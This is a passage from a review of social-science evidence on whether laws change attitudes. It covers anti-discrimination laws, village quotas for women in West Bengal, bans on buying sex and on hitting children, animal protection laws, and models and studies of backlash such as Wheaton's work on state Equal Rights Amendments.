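Researchers chose the Dallas–Fort Worth area because Texas had no state law protecting gay workers and only some of its cities did. Fort Worth banned discrimination by private employers in 2000 and Dallas did so in 2002, while neighbours such as Arlington, Plano and Irving had no such ban. Twelve students asked 252 store managers about jobs while wearing a cap that said either "Gay and Proud" or "Texan and Proud". An experimenter put the cap on the student, who was not supposed to look at it, so that expecting hostility would not change the student's behaviour. Afterwards the student and two people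 listening to a recording rated the manager from 0 to 6 on qualities such as rudeness and helpfulness.

| | Helpfulness, cities without a law | Helpfulness, cities with a law | Rudeness, cities without a law | Rudeness, cities with a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gay and Proud" | 4.04 | 4.37 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| "Texan and Proud" | 4.16 | 4.05 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

In cities without an anti-discrimination law, managers were ruder and less helpful to the apparently gay applicants than to the others, while in cities with one, they were slightly more polite and clearly more helpful to the apparently gay applicants. The difference between the two kinds of city was statistically significant, even after Barron and Hebl controlled for the number of same-sex couples nearby, the local vote for a conservative presidential candidate and whether the company had its own anti-discrimination policy.

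The figures for rudeness are less encouraging than they first appear. Compared with the other applicants, the gay applicants did 0.36 points better in cities with a law, but 0.22 of those points come from managers there being ruder to the students in the "Texan" cap. Managers in Dallas may just like displays of Texan pride less than managers in Irving do. The results for helpfulness are better evidence, because three-quarters of the difference in helpfulness comes from better treatment of the gay applicants.

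Barron and Hebl also had no measurements from before the laws. Managers in Dallas and Fort Worth may already have been friendlier to gay people in 1999, for reasons that votes and census figures don't capture. The Fort Worth council passed its ban by six votes to one. A conservative Republican member had changed his position after a local man told him about losing his job for being gay. A city where that can happen may differ from its neighbours in other ways.

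Their telephone survey of 111 people in the area gives another reason for doubt. Among those who worked in the two cities with a law, 30 per cent named gay people as a protected group without prompting, compared with 15 per cent elsewhere. But when asked directly whether the law protected gay people from discrimination at work, 57 per cent said yes in the cities with a law and 48 per cent in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

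If managers knew no more than these respondents, only about 9 in 100 believed such a law existed because their city had one. To account for the whole 0.44-point difference in helpfulness, each of those nine would have had to become nearly 5 points more helpful to gay applicants on a 0-to-6 scale. Managers probably know more about employment law than the average resident, and Barron and Hebl argue that a law can influence people who have never heard of it, through neighbours who have. Still, at least part of the difference probably existed before the laws.

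The survey also asked whether people in the respondent's community thought it acceptable to treat gay people worse than others. Respondents in the cities with a law were less likely to say yes, although the correlation was weak, at 0.23. The question measured a perceived norm, and neither the survey nor the shop visits measured what anyone felt about gay people.

### Interviewers in Houston

To rule out older differences between cities, Barron and Hebl ran an experiment with 229 people in Houston, which did not protect gay private-sector workers from discrimination. Each participant took a short computer course on how to interview job applicants. The course told a randomly chosen group that discrimination over sexual orientation was illegal in Houston and told the rest that it was legal. Each participant then interviewed an applicant for an office manager job. The applicant was really a member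 of the research team, with a CV that listed a gay and lesbian student group and a backpack with a "Gay and Proud" badge.

Interviewers who had learned that discrimination was illegal seemed more at ease. Per thousand words, they used 0.9 anxious words such as "stressed" and "worried", compared with 2.0 in the other group, and hesitated with sounds such as "um" and "er" about 27 times, compared with 35. Their interviews also tended to be longer, though this difference was statistically significant only by a lenient test.

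Before the course, 92.5 per cent of participants already thought that discrimination against gay workers was illegal in Houston. Most of those taught that it was illegal therefore learned nothing new, while most of those taught that it was legal learned that they had been wrong. This makes the experiment better evidence of what happens when people discover that a group lacks legal protection than of what happens when a group gains it.

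The anxious words also may not have reflected prejudice. Interviewers mostly used them to describe the pressures of the job and to ask how the applicant would cope. They might have asked this because they doubted that a gay man could handle stress, or because office managers have stressful jobs. A comparison with straight applicants would have helped show which, but every applicant in the experiment appeared to be gay.

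Barron and Hebl dropped about half of the participants from most of the analysis. They excluded gay and bisexual interviewers, interviewers who had not noticed that the applicant was gay, and those who did not accept or remember what the course had said about the law. The last exclusion is risky because someone who refuses to believe that discrimination is legal may be unusually sympathetic to gay people, and more people in the "legal" group failed this check. Removing them could make the rest of that group look colder than the average participant.

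### Measuring prejudice directly

Burke and Sommers asked participants how they felt about the group that the law protected. They chose people with depression as the group because most participants were unsure whether the law protected them. In pilot tests, people would not believe that employers could legally reject members of a religious minority, or that the law protected sex offenders. They found either rule plausible for people with depression.

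Participants in the United States read about Amy, who did not get a job because she told the interviewer that she took medication for depression. She sued, and the judge explained either that such discrimination was illegal, so she won, or that it was legal, so she lost. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards people with depression and whether they would want to avoid them as friends or relatives. They also said whether they approved of this kind of discrimination and whether they thought most Americans did.

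The answers depended on how much participants trusted the courts, measured by questions such as whether people should accept judges' decisions they think are wrong. The table shows the effect of reading that discrimination was illegal rather than legal, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. "High" and "low" trust mean one standard deviation above and below the average. The first experiment had 250 participants and the second had 483.

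| | High trust, first experiment | High trust, second experiment | Low trust, first experiment | Low trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings about people with depression | +0.46 | +0.28 | −0.39 | −0.29 |
| Own approval of discrimination | −0.98 | −0.73 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Belief that most Americans approve of it | −0.75 | −0.64 | No clear effect | +0.31 |

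In two experiments, people who trusted the courts felt better about people with depression when the law protected them, while those who distrusted the courts felt worse, by almost as much. These results imply an effect of roughly zero for someone with average trust. They are good evidence for Bilz and Nadler's view that persuasion depends on trust in the lawmaker, but give little reason to expect an anti-discrimination law to reduce prejudice in the population as a whole.

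For people with average trust, reading that discrimination was illegal reduced approval of it by about half a standard deviation but barely changed their feelings about people with depression. The measure of approval combined moral judgement (whether such discrimination was wrong) with policy support (whether it should be illegal). Like the white Americans who supported integration in principle, participants could object to unfair hiring without feeling any warmer toward the people it harmed.

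People who distrusted the courts may have reacted out of sympathy for whoever lost, rather than hostility to a protected group. In the first experiment, they also liked Amy better when she lost. Someone who thinks judges serve the powerful may side with anyone they rule against, and extend that sympathy to other people with depression. Burke and Sommers had no group that read about Amy without being told what the law said, so they can't tell whether protection changed people's feelings, the lack of it did, or both.

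The second experiment also measured participants' tendency to give flattering answers about themselves. This tendency did not explain the results, which makes it less likely that participants were merely being polite. But they all answered online straight after reading about one case, so the effects might not have lasted a week.

An experiment on age discrimination by Cox and Barron, cited by Burke and Sommers, suggests that details of enforcement can also affect attitudes. People who read that the law set a high standard of proof for victims of age discrimination judged older people less suitable for their jobs than did those who read that it set a low one. This judgment is closer to a stereotype about ability than to dislike. A study of Indian villages measured both stereotypes and dislike.

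### Women leaders in West Bengal

In 1993 India amended its constitution to reserve a third of village council seats and a third of chief councillor posts for women. The state of West Bengal began reserving the chief's post in 1998. It chose every third council from numbered lists, starting with the first council at one election and the second at the next, which made the choice effectively random. Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2009) could therefore compare villages that had had a woman in charge with otherwise similar villages that had not. For *Powerful Women*, they surveyed more than 13,000 people in one district, Birbhum.

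The study tests the effect of exposure to women leaders much more than the effect of the law's message. Every village in the district had the same quota law, so comparing villages can't detect a change in attitudes that the law's message caused equally in all of them. If the law had persuaded every man in Birbhum equally that women belonged in politics, the study would have found no effect. It would also miss any resentment of the quotas that was equally strong in villages whose turn had not yet come.

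Villagers' ratings of their actual leaders were hard to interpret. Men rated the first woman to hold a reserved post about 0.2 standard deviations below the leaders of councils without a quota. Yet these women's councils built or repaired more public works, of similar quality, and villagers reported paying fewer bribes. But women leaders tended to invest in things that women wanted more than men did, such as drinking water, so men's low ratings may not have reflected prejudice. The second woman to hold the post was rated as highly as leaders elsewhere, but parties may have learned to pick better candidates by then.

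Beaman and colleagues asked villagers to judge imaginary leaders. In one test, villagers heard a recorded speech in which a leader answered a complaint about a broken well by asking everyone to contribute money and work. Some heard a man give the speech, and others heard a woman give the same one. Men judged the woman to be less effective in villages that had never had a leadership post reserved for women, but this gap disappeared in villages that had.

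A sorting task like the one in the American studies of anti-gay bias gave a similar result for stereotypes. Men in villages that had never had a reserved post found it easier to pair male names with leadership and female names with domestic activities. This bias was about two-thirds smaller in villages that had had one.

Men's preference for male leaders did not weaken. In another sorting task, men associated male leaders with good qualities more readily than female ones, whether or not a woman had led their council. Men also rated how they felt about leaders in general on a ten-step ladder. Those without experience of a reserved post put male leaders about 1.4 steps above female ones, compared with nearly 1.7 steps among those with that experience, although the increase was only borderline significant. Relative to how widely answers varied, the gap in liking was about ten times as large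 as the gap in judged effectiveness that had disappeared.

Economists call the first kind of bias statistical discrimination, because it rests on beliefs about what a group can do, and the second kind taste-based discrimination. Bénabou and Tirole's model, in which laws change what people believe but not what they care about, would predict this pattern. Here, though, men seem to have learned from watching a woman do the job. Their judgements of women's effectiveness improved mainly among those who at least knew their chief councillor's name.

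Women's attitudes hardly changed on any of these measures. In villages with their first woman leader, women's stereotypes about leadership became stronger. Beaman and colleagues suggest that women were less involved in local politics and so had less chance to learn from it. Women were less likely than men to know the chief councillor's name or to have had contact with him or her.

Women's chances of election improved anyway, but only where the council chief's post had been reserved for women at both previous elections. In 2008, women won 10.7 per cent of the ordinary seats open to both sexes on those councils, compared with 4.9 per cent where the post had never been reserved. Only 20 councils in the district had been reserved twice, so the exact figures are uncertain. Voters' beliefs may have changed, which would explain part of the increase, but women who had led a council could also have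 encouraged others to stand.

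## Have laws on prostitution, corporal punishment and animals changed moral views?

Children and animals can't show voters what they are capable of and stand for election, as a woman who had led a village council in West Bengal could, so adults have to make the case for laws that protect them. Legislators often pass these laws, and bans on buying sex, partly to declare that a practice is wrong. If such declarations can change moral views, the effect should be easier to find with these laws than with a smoking ban.

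### Norway's ban on buying sex

Norway made it a crime to buy sex, but not to sell it, in January 2009. One of the government's stated aims was to change attitudes. According to Kjonnsforskning.no's *Ban on the purchase of sex has changed attitudes*, the economists Andreas Kotsadam and Niklas Jakobsson sent 2,500 Norwegians a questionnaire about prostitution before the ban took effect and asked them the same questions a year later. They did much the same in Sweden, where buying sex had been illegal since 1999 and the law did not change.

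Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2010) report in *Do Laws Affect Attitudes?* that Norway's ban on buying sex did not affect moral attitudes towards prostitution in the general population. But people in Oslo became more negative about buying sex. Kotsadam told Kjonnsforskning.no that Oslo residents also became more favourable to the ban, and that young people's views of prostitution hardened more than those of other age groups.

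The economists explain the Oslo result by suggesting that prostitution was more visible there, so the law meant more to residents. The national and local results are compatible, because only about one Norwegian in eight lives in Oslo. A shift of 1 point there on a ten-point scale would move the national average by little more than a tenth of a point. But researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one that seems to have changed. If they test ten groups in which nothing happened, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one result will look statistically significant.

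The comparison with Sweden has two weaknesses. Jonsson (2023) acknowledges in *Does criminalizing the purchase of sex reduce sex-buying?* that nobody can check whether attitudes in the two countries had been following parallel trends, because there was only one survey before the ban. Sweden had also adopted the same law earlier, which can distort the estimate if its own ban was still changing attitudes, though that seems unlikely to matter much ten years later.

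The same economists later wrote a paper using surveys up to 2010. *Can the legal framework for prostitution influence the acceptability of buying sex?* (Escot, Belope-Nguema and colleagues, 2021) reports that they again found no statistically significant change in how wrong Norwegians thought it was to pay for sex, but did find that Norwegians bought less sex. Jonsson added a survey from 2014. The share of Norwegians who knew somebody who had recently bought sex fell from about 10 per cent before the ban to 5 per cent in 2014, while in Sweden it fell from 4 to 2 per cent. Once she adjusted for age, sex, education and marriage, however, the law's estimated effect was not statistically significant. Some Norwegians may also have become less willing to admit that their friends bought sex.

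Norway's official 2014 evaluation, Vista Analyse's *Evaluering av forbudet mot kjøp av seksuelle tjenester*, nevertheless concluded that the law had affected attitudes. Its English summary cites the economists' findings about young men and Oslo but leaves out the finding that moral attitudes in the general population did not change. The summary also says that people in Oslo were more negative about buying sex than other Norwegians, but that could have been true before the ban.

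### Sweden and Spain

Support for Sweden's own ban appears to have risen sharply. Holmström and Skilbrei (2017), in *The Swedish Sex Purchase Act*, report that 32 per cent of Swedes in a 1996 survey thought a man who bought sex should be treated as a criminal. In 1999, the year the ban took effect, 76 per cent supported it. But the two surveys asked different questions, and some people may support a ban without thinking that buyers should be treated as criminals. There was also no comparison country, and both questions measured support for a policy rather than moral views. Some of the increase had faded by 2012, when 65 per cent of Swedes, and barely half of men, wanted to keep the law.

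Swedes may also have taken a message from the law that legislators did not intend. The legislators wanted to punish buyers and help sellers, whom they regarded as the weaker party. Yet in 2008, 59 per cent of survey respondents thought selling sex should be a crime too. Some researchers conclude that the ban increased support for punishing sellers because it drew attention to prostitution as a problem. That is possible, but many Swedes may have wanted to punish both parties even before the ban. Another researcher, Waltman, thinks the survey question's wording led some respondents to believe it was about pimps and traffickers.

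Escot and colleagues tested the law's effect more directly in an experiment with 997 people in Spain, where buying sex was neither banned nor regulated. Each person read four descriptions of an imagined Spanish sex trade and rated from 0 to 10 how acceptable it was for a man to buy sex from a woman. The average rating was 3.99 when buying sex was legal in the description and 3.18 when it was a crime. Criminalization lowered ratings by about 0.4 points when the description mentioned trafficking and pimps, and by about 1.3 points when it said there was little of either. Respondents apparently gave the law less weight when they had another strong reason to object.

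Everyone in the experiment saw both legal and illegal versions, so they could easily have noticed that the law differed between them and adjusted their answers to match. The legal version also described selling sex as equal in law to any other occupation, which is a stronger endorsement than allowing it. As in Lane and colleagues' experiments, some respondents may have been judging the man as a lawbreaker rather than changing their view of prostitution.

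### Sweden's ban on hitting children

Kotsadam used hitting children as an example of how hard it is to separate a law from the trend behind it. In 1979, Sweden became the first country to ban it altogether. The ban is part of the Parental Code and has no penalty of its own, although the criminal law on assault still applies. According to Leviner, in *The Swedish Prohibition against Corporal Punishment*, one objective was to change attitudes, and later studies show remarkable changes in parents' views.

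Durrant, in *Findings of International Research on Law Reform*, reports that 53 per cent of Swedish adults approved of physical punishment in 1965, 26 per cent in 1981, 11 per cent in 1995 and 8 per cent in 2011. But Roberts (2000), in *Changing public attitudes towards corporal punishment*, gathered the published polls and found that support had begun to fall years before Sweden's ban, and that the ban did not speed up the fall. He concluded that the law did not change public opinion and may instead have resulted from it.

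Durrant's figures can't settle whether the fall in approval sped up, because the answer depends on the measure. In percentage points, the fall slowed from 1.7 a year between 1965 and 1981 to 1.1 a year between 1981 and 1995. But as a proportion of those who still approved, it sped up from about 4 per cent a year to about 6 per cent. The series also has no poll between 1965 and 1981, so it can't show how much of the earlier fall came after the ban.

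Supporters of the law could reply that the trend before 1979 was partly due to earlier laws. Sweden removed parents' defence against assault charges in 1957, and in 1966 it deleted a provision allowing mild physical punishment. But according to *The Swedish Ban on Corporal Punishment*, 60 per cent of Swedes in a 1971 poll did not know that the law no longer excused physical punishment. The message of the earlier reforms can't have changed those people's minds, though some might have heard the arguments that led to the reforms.

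After the 1979 ban, the Swedish government ran a large publicity campaign, and within a year more than 90 per cent of Swedes knew about the law. *Physical Punishment in Childhood and Adolescence* describes a survey taken a few years after the ban, in which just over half of Swedish caregivers said they had at some time hit their children. That was about twice the share of adults who approved of physical punishment in 1981. Some caregivers had presumably done it before the ban, and others may have lost their tempers and regretted it.

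### Five countries in 2007

Bussmann, Erthal and Schroth (2009), in *The Effect of Banning Corporal Punishment in Europe*, separately measured parents' approval of corporal punishment, their use of it and their knowledge of the law. They interviewed 1,000 parents in each of five countries, mostly in late 2007. Sweden, Austria and Germany had bans, while Spain and France did not.

| | Ban since | Parents who knew of the ban | Had given a mild slap on the face | Had repeatedly used severe punishment | Thought they could not manage without some physical punishment |
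|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1979 | Almost 90% | 14% | 3% | 18% |
| Austria | 1989 | 32% | 50% | About 14% | 15–20% |
| Germany | 2000 | 31% | 43% | About 14% | 15–20% |
| Spain | No ban | – | 55% | 48% | 15–20% |
| France | No ban | – | 72% | 47% | 43% |

Parents used severe punishment, such as beatings and hard slaps, far more in the two countries without a ban. But Spanish parents were no more likely than Swedish ones to think physical punishment unavoidable. When asked whether a slap was better than refusing to speak to a child, however, 31 per cent of Spanish parents agreed, compared with 6 per cent of Swedish parents. Many people evidently rejected hitting in principle but still thought it justified on some occasions.

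By 2007, most Austrian and German parents did not know that their country had banned corporal punishment. Awareness was equally low in both countries, although Germany had briefly publicised its law and Austria had not. Yet far fewer parents in these countries used severe punishment than in Spain or France. Either the bans had influenced parents who had never heard of them, perhaps through teachers or doctors, or much of the difference had other causes.

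The parents' own childhoods suggest that much of the difference between countries predated Sweden's ban. Parents born before 1962 were at least 17 when the ban began, so they had grown up without one. Among them, 24 per cent of Swedes described a violent upbringing, compared with 51 per cent of Austrians, 56 per cent of Germans and 72 per cent of parents in both Spain and France. The countries already ranked in much the same order a generation before the survey.

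The same figures also contain some evidence for the bans. In both Austria and Germany, the share of these older parents who treated their own children violently was 37 points lower than the share who had grown up with violence. The difference was only 18 points in Spain and 26 in France. But these figures rely on what parents remember from their childhood and what they say they do now, and parents have more reason to understate their own violence where it is illegal. They also measure conduct rather than approval.

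Bussmann and colleagues conclude that there can no longer be any doubt that bans reduce violence. They found that parents who believed physical punishment was illegal used it less, even after allowing for how the parents had themselves been treated. But Nadler argues that people tend to assume the law matches their own moral intuitions. So a father who would never hit his daughter may just assume that hitting is illegal.

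Other comparisons between countries have the same weakness. *Parental Use of Corporal Punishment in Europe* found that, across six countries, the odds of parents reporting frequent physical punishment were 1.7 times higher where it was legal. Yet about 9 per cent of parents reported it in both Romania and Bulgaria, which had bans. That is closer to the 12 per cent in Turkey, which had no ban, than to the 3 per cent in Germany, which had one.

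### Before and after other bans

*The positive impact of prohibition of corporal punishment on children* (2023), a summary of the case for bans, calls the evidence of change strong but says that only a few countries have research from both before and after their bans.

Figures from New Zealand, which banned physical punishment in 2007, fit the idea that a ban changes attitudes better than Sweden's do. According to Durrant, 87 per cent of adults in 1993 thought a parent could smack a child in some circumstances. In polls in 1998, 2000 and 2008 the figure was between 52 and 58 per cent, and by 2013 it was 40. Approval therefore seems to have stopped falling for about a decade and then fallen again after the ban, which a steady trend can't explain. Fear of prosecution probably wasn't the reason, because over 11 reporting periods the police attended 143 cases of smacking and prosecuted only nine.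 But there was no comparison country, and New Zealanders argued fiercely about the ban for years, so the debate could have changed minds as much as the law did.

Attitudes in Germany changed less. In 1996, about one in five parents thought that slapping was sometimes the best or easiest way to deal with a child, and about one in five still thought so in 2001, shortly after the ban. But the share of young people who said a parent had at some time slapped them hard across the face fell from 44 per cent in 1992 to 14 per cent in 2002, though most of that decade came before the ban.

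Researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, looked at trends in 24 countries, nine with bans on physical punishment and 15 without. They reported that countries where parents already approved less of physical punishment were more likely to introduce a ban, and that trends after a ban varied widely. The title of a related paper by Smarrelli, Wu and Hares (2024), *Legislating to Prevent Violence against Children*, goes on to call bans "necessary but not enough". There is good evidence that bans are not enough, since many parents in countries with bans still hit their children. It is harder to show that they are necessary, because approval of physical punishment fell in Sweden before the 1979 ban.

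*No Evidence That Anti-Domestic Violence Laws Reduce Violent Child Discipline* (Wu and Pesando, 2025), a study with a control group, used surveys from 27 countries, 12 of which had introduced a law against domestic violence before their latest survey. In Africa, such laws mostly concern violence between partners. After the laws, caregivers were more likely to say that a child needs physical punishment to be brought up properly. This result is fragile, because the estimate changed direction and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fewer differences between people and countries.

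Even so, this study shows no sign that the laws reduced approval of hitting children. Wu and Pesando also cite Xu, who found that women in African countries became much less likely to justify violence by husbands after these laws. If both results are right, people can come to reject violence against one group in the home without rejecting it against another.

### Beneficiaries who cannot speak for themselves

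A marriage law may change attitudes partly because gay people feel safe enough to tell their colleagues about their partners. Young children whose parents have stopped smacking them are unlikely to influence adults in the same way. Other people have to bring children's interests to the public's attention, and they usually start before there is a law.

In Sweden, a badly beaten three-year-old girl was taken to hospital in 1975. A court acquitted her father, ruling that he had not exceeded his right to punish her. In 1977, an exhibition on child abuse in Stockholm drew 60,000 visitors. Parliament banned corporal punishment in 1979, and charities such as Save the Children kept campaigning for decades. Because the same people argued against corporal punishment before and after the ban, the law's effect is especially hard to separate from that of their campaigning.

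It is also harder to tell whether such a law has worked. Hitting usually happens in private, and the person best placed to report it is often the one who did it. Researchers can get round this by asking older children. In Sweden, the share of 15- to 17-year-olds who reported violence from a caregiver fell from 19 per cent in 2008 to 13 per cent in 2017. Animals such as foxes and mink can't be surveyed, so this method doesn't work for laws that protect them.

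A ban on hitting children could keep lowering approval of it for a generation after the law passes. Bussmann and colleagues found that parents who had been hit by their own parents were more likely to approve of hitting and to do it. If a ban led some parents to stop, their children might later be less inclined to hit their own. The evidence for this is only a correlation between childhood experience and later conduct. Laws protecting animals can't change views in this way, because voters never experienced the treatment those laws ban.

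### Hunting, fur, dog meat and sentience

None of these studies of prostitution or physical punishment measured attitudes to animals, so they offer no direct evidence on whether animal law increases moral concern for animals. Moral concern is the weight people give to an animal's interests for its own sake. A poll showing that a ban is popular isn't enough to show such an increase, because people can support a law for other reasons. In Britain, for example, a voter might want to keep the ban on hunting foxes with dogs because he dislikes the sort of people who hunt.

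It would be better to ask people what they would give up for the animals, or how they regard animals the law doesn't cover. If the hunting ban had increased moral concern for animals in general, some of its supporters should also have become more troubled by the treatment of farmed chickens. Scotland banned hunting with dogs in 2002, and England and Wales followed in 2005. If pollsters had asked the same questions throughout those years, they could have compared Scots with people in England and Wales, who didn't yet have a ban, which could have helped isolate the law's effect.

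The ban on fur farming is a less promising test. Only about a dozen fur farms remained in Britain when Parliament legislated against them in 2000, and shops could still sell imported fur. Hardly anyone had to change their behaviour, so Allport's idea that feelings follow conduct could not apply to most of the public. People might still have taken the ban as a sign that fur farming was cruel, but much of the campaigning that could have convinced them of this came earlier.

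South Korea passed a law against the dog-meat trade in January 2024, but the penalties for breeding, killing or selling dogs for food do not start until February 2027. The law does not punish people for eating dog meat. If diners' attitudes changed between those dates, fear of punishment could not be the reason. Researchers would still need to allow for the fall in dog-meat eating that began before the law, and for the farms and restaurants that began preparing to close after it passed.

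Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 is closer to a pure statement. It recognises vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and their relatives as sentient, meaning capable of feelings such as pain, and sets up a committee to report on whether ministers have considered their welfare. It does not make boiling a crab alive an offence. People may defer to the law more readily about crabs than about dogs, because few have thought much about what a crab can feel. A researcher could test this by telling some people about the Act and measuring everyone's concern for crabs and for insects, which the Act does not cover, before and after. Any effect on the wider public would depend on how many people had heard of the Act, and most German parents did not even know about their country's ban on hitting children.

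## When do laws provoke opposition, and do gains last?

A law can anger many people only if they have heard of it. Britain's hunting ban was notorious before it became law, and in 2002 about 400,000 people marched through London, largely to oppose it. People who saw the march on television learned that many others opposed the ban, which was not the impression its supporters wanted them to get.

In *Inexpressive Law*, Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2010) call a law "inexpressive" when its message fails to overcome norms that are hard to change. They argue that such a law can push people's values away from its aim.

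### How protest can defeat a law

*Unjust Laws and Illegal Norms* (2008), by the same three researchers, explains the mechanism, with hunting as one example. A new ban has three effects. The penalty deters hunting. Some people also internalise the ban, meaning they come to think hunting is wrong and feel guilty if they do it. Others think the law is unfair and protest. Protest reveals their values more clearly than poaching would, because a poacher might only want the meat. People who see the protest may come to dislike the law more themselves. The ban reduces hunting only if deterrence and internalisation together outweigh the effect of the protest.

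A simplified version of the model shows how a harsh law can backfire. Suppose 100 villagers rate how wrong hunting is, and their ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Hunting gives each villager 5 points of pleasure, and they hunt if that exceeds their rating plus any fine. Without a ban, 50 villagers hunt. A ban persuades everyone to raise their rating by 1. But villagers protest if the fine is higher than their rating, and every 15 protesters lower everyone's rating by 1.

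With a fine of 2, only 10 villagers protest at first. Their protest lowers everyone's rating by two-thirds of a point, so about seven more join in, and this continues until 30 are protesting.

| Fine | Protesters | Average rating of how wrong hunting is | Hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 2 | 50 |
| 4 | 90 | 0 | 60 |

The smallest fine works best. A fine of 2 still reduces hunting, but only because villagers fear it. They now think hunting is less wrong than they did before the ban. With a fine of 4, more people hunt than if there were no ban.

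These results depend on how contagious protest is. If it took 30 protesters to lower the ratings by 1, a fine of 4 would cut the number of hunters to 15. As real-world evidence, Carbonara and colleagues cite two studies which found that illegal file sharing rose after music companies began suing people for it. That fits the theory, but the lawsuits may also have encouraged file sharing without any protest, by showing people how common it was.

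All the villagers change their ratings by the same amount. But in *Inexpressive Law*, Carbonara and colleagues conclude that such a law can divide a society that used to agree. This might happen if some villagers heard mostly from the government and others mostly from the protesters.

### Men and the Equal Rights Amendments

In *Laws, Beliefs, and Backlash*, Wheaton (2022) offers a theory of how laws can cause backlash even without protests. In his model, people care what their children will believe, and children learn partly from their parents and partly from the law. Suppose views run from 0 (very liberal) to 100 (very conservative), and a father's view is 50. His son's view will be the average of the view the father expresses and the law's position. If the law moves from 50 to 0 and the father still expresses 50, his son will end up at 25. If the father cares equally about expressing his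 true view and about his son sharing it, his best choice is to express 60, so that his son ends up at 30.

The new law makes this father sound more conservative, but it still makes his son more liberal than he is. If parents care enough about their children's views, the backlash also passes to the next generation. The model also predicts that liberals will sound more conservative after a liberal law, because the law's influence means they need to do less persuading themselves.

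Wheaton tested this on the Equal Rights Amendments that American states added to their constitutions, mostly in the 1970s, to declare men and women equal. A national survey asked people to rate their views on a seven-point scale from an equal role for women to "a woman's place is the home". After a state adopted an amendment, the share of men on the equal side fell by 15 percentage points relative to other states. Women's views did not change significantly. The drop among men was about as large when Wheaton compared only counties on either side of a state border, and he found no sign that it faded over the following decades.

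He also tried to separate the effect of the law from that of the campaign for it, which few of the studies in earlier sections could do. In states where an amendment reached the ballot but failed, men's support for equality did not change significantly compared with states that had no vote. It fell by almost 18 points in states where an amendment passed, compared with states where one failed. News coverage doesn't seem to explain the drop. Some people in southern New Mexico, for example, get their television news from Texas, and such viewers became, if anything, more favourable to equality when the neighbouring state adopted an amendment.

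Men with children reacted more strongly than other men, as the model predicts. But although the model explains why a father would exaggerate his views in front of his son, it doesn't explain why he would do so to a survey interviewer.

The survey also has little data on men's views before the amendments. It ran every other year and first asked the question in 1972. Of the 16 amendments Wheaton's estimates rely on, 11 had passed by the end of 1973, so those states had at most one earlier survey. His finding that men's views were not already diverging therefore rests on the other five.

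Support for equality was rising across the country at the time. It kept rising among men in the states with amendments, but from a lower level, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Do Social Laws Always Cause a Backlash?* Wheaton told the magazine that the amendments set back belief in equality "by about a decade or so".

### Is backlash the rule?

Wheaton argues that nearly every major American social policy law of the past half-century, liberal or conservative, has provoked a backlash.

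| Legal change | Attitude measured | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| States ban same-sex marriage | Warmth towards gay people, 0 to 100 | +2.7 |
| Same-sex marriage becomes legal | Warmth towards gay people, 0 to 100 | −4.7 |
| States legalise medical marijuana | Support for legal marijuana | −4.4 points |
| Supreme Court ends bans on interracial marriage | White support for interracial marriage | −8.5 points |
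| Supreme Court legalises abortion | Support for abortion | −9.4 points |
| Supreme Court allows the death penalty again | Support for the death penalty | −5.2 points |

Several of these estimates are weaker than those for the Equal Rights Amendments. Wheaton argues that earlier trends are unlikely to explain a backlash, because the states that pass liberal laws are usually becoming more liberal anyway. This argument is sound when states choose their own laws, but not when the Supreme Court imposes a liberal rule, because the law then changes only in the states that had resisted it. Suppose white support for interracial marriage rose by 15 points where such marriages were already legal and by 6.5 points where the Court legalised them. The method would show a fall of 8.5 points, although support had risen everywhere. Wheaton had only two polls on this question, from 1958 and 1968, so he could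 not check for such a difference in trends.

His results for the Civil Rights Act of 1964 are also more mixed than his summary of them. He measured whether white people would vote for a black presidential candidate, and found that the change depended on the black share of the local population. His estimates imply that white Southerners became less willing where black residents made up more than about 26 per cent of the population, and more willing elsewhere in the South.

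Economic laws did not provoke a clear backlash. After the minimum wage rose, people were about 4 points less likely to say that the government wastes tax money. Wheaton suggests that few people base their identity on a tax rate or a minimum wage.

In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) used online experiments, large surveys and a natural experiment to look for backlash against gay rights, and found none. According to the University of California, Irvine, they questioned more than 2,400 people in early June 2013, a few weeks before the Supreme Court ruled in favour of gay rights in two cases. In *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016), they report that even evangelical Christians showed no sign of turning against gay people.

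Part of the disagreement with Wheaton is about definitions. Bishin and colleagues define backlash as a sharply negative and lasting change in opinion, and a fall of 4.7 on a 100-point scale may not qualify. The comparisons also differ, since an experiment shows how people react to news of a gay rights victory, while Wheaton compares people whose own state's law has changed with people elsewhere. Even so, if nearly every social policy law provoked a backlash, there should have been some trace of it among evangelicals. Flores and Barclay's panel is also evidence against Wheaton's result, because anti-gay attitudes fell most in the states that had just introduced same-sex marriage.

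### Louder opponents

Opponents can become louder without becoming more numerous. Manning and Masella (2023), in *The Dynamics of the Debate About Gay Rights*, measured this in American newspapers. They used 1.2 million speeches from Congress to find the 30 two-word phrases most typical of politicians who voted for gay rights and the 30 most typical of those who voted against. They then searched for these phrases in about 4,500 digitised newspapers.

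Phrases typical of supporters began to spread in newspapers in the mid-1980s, at first in articles about HIV. Those typical of opponents began to spread five to ten years later and eventually caught up. When a state introduced same-sex marriage, the use of both surged for at least three years, with a larger surge in opponents' phrases. Public support for same-sex marriage rose from 12 per cent in 1988 to 56 per cent in 2014. A reader who judged public opinion by the newspapers could easily have inferred a backlash while support was growing.

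The method probably exaggerates the opponents' share of the coverage. In Congress, opponents talked mostly about marriage, while supporters talked more about discrimination and hate crimes. A neutral report of a state's first same-sex weddings would therefore tend to contain phrases that the method counts as anti-gay.

### Churchgoers in secular countries

*The Secular Divide and GAL/TAN Politics* (2026) looks for backlash among religious people in 24 European countries, using the same survey as Aksoy and colleagues. Laws recognising same-sex couples had more divergent effects in more secular countries. Core church members became more hostile to homosexuality while most other people became more liberal, which fits the first section's definition of polarisation.

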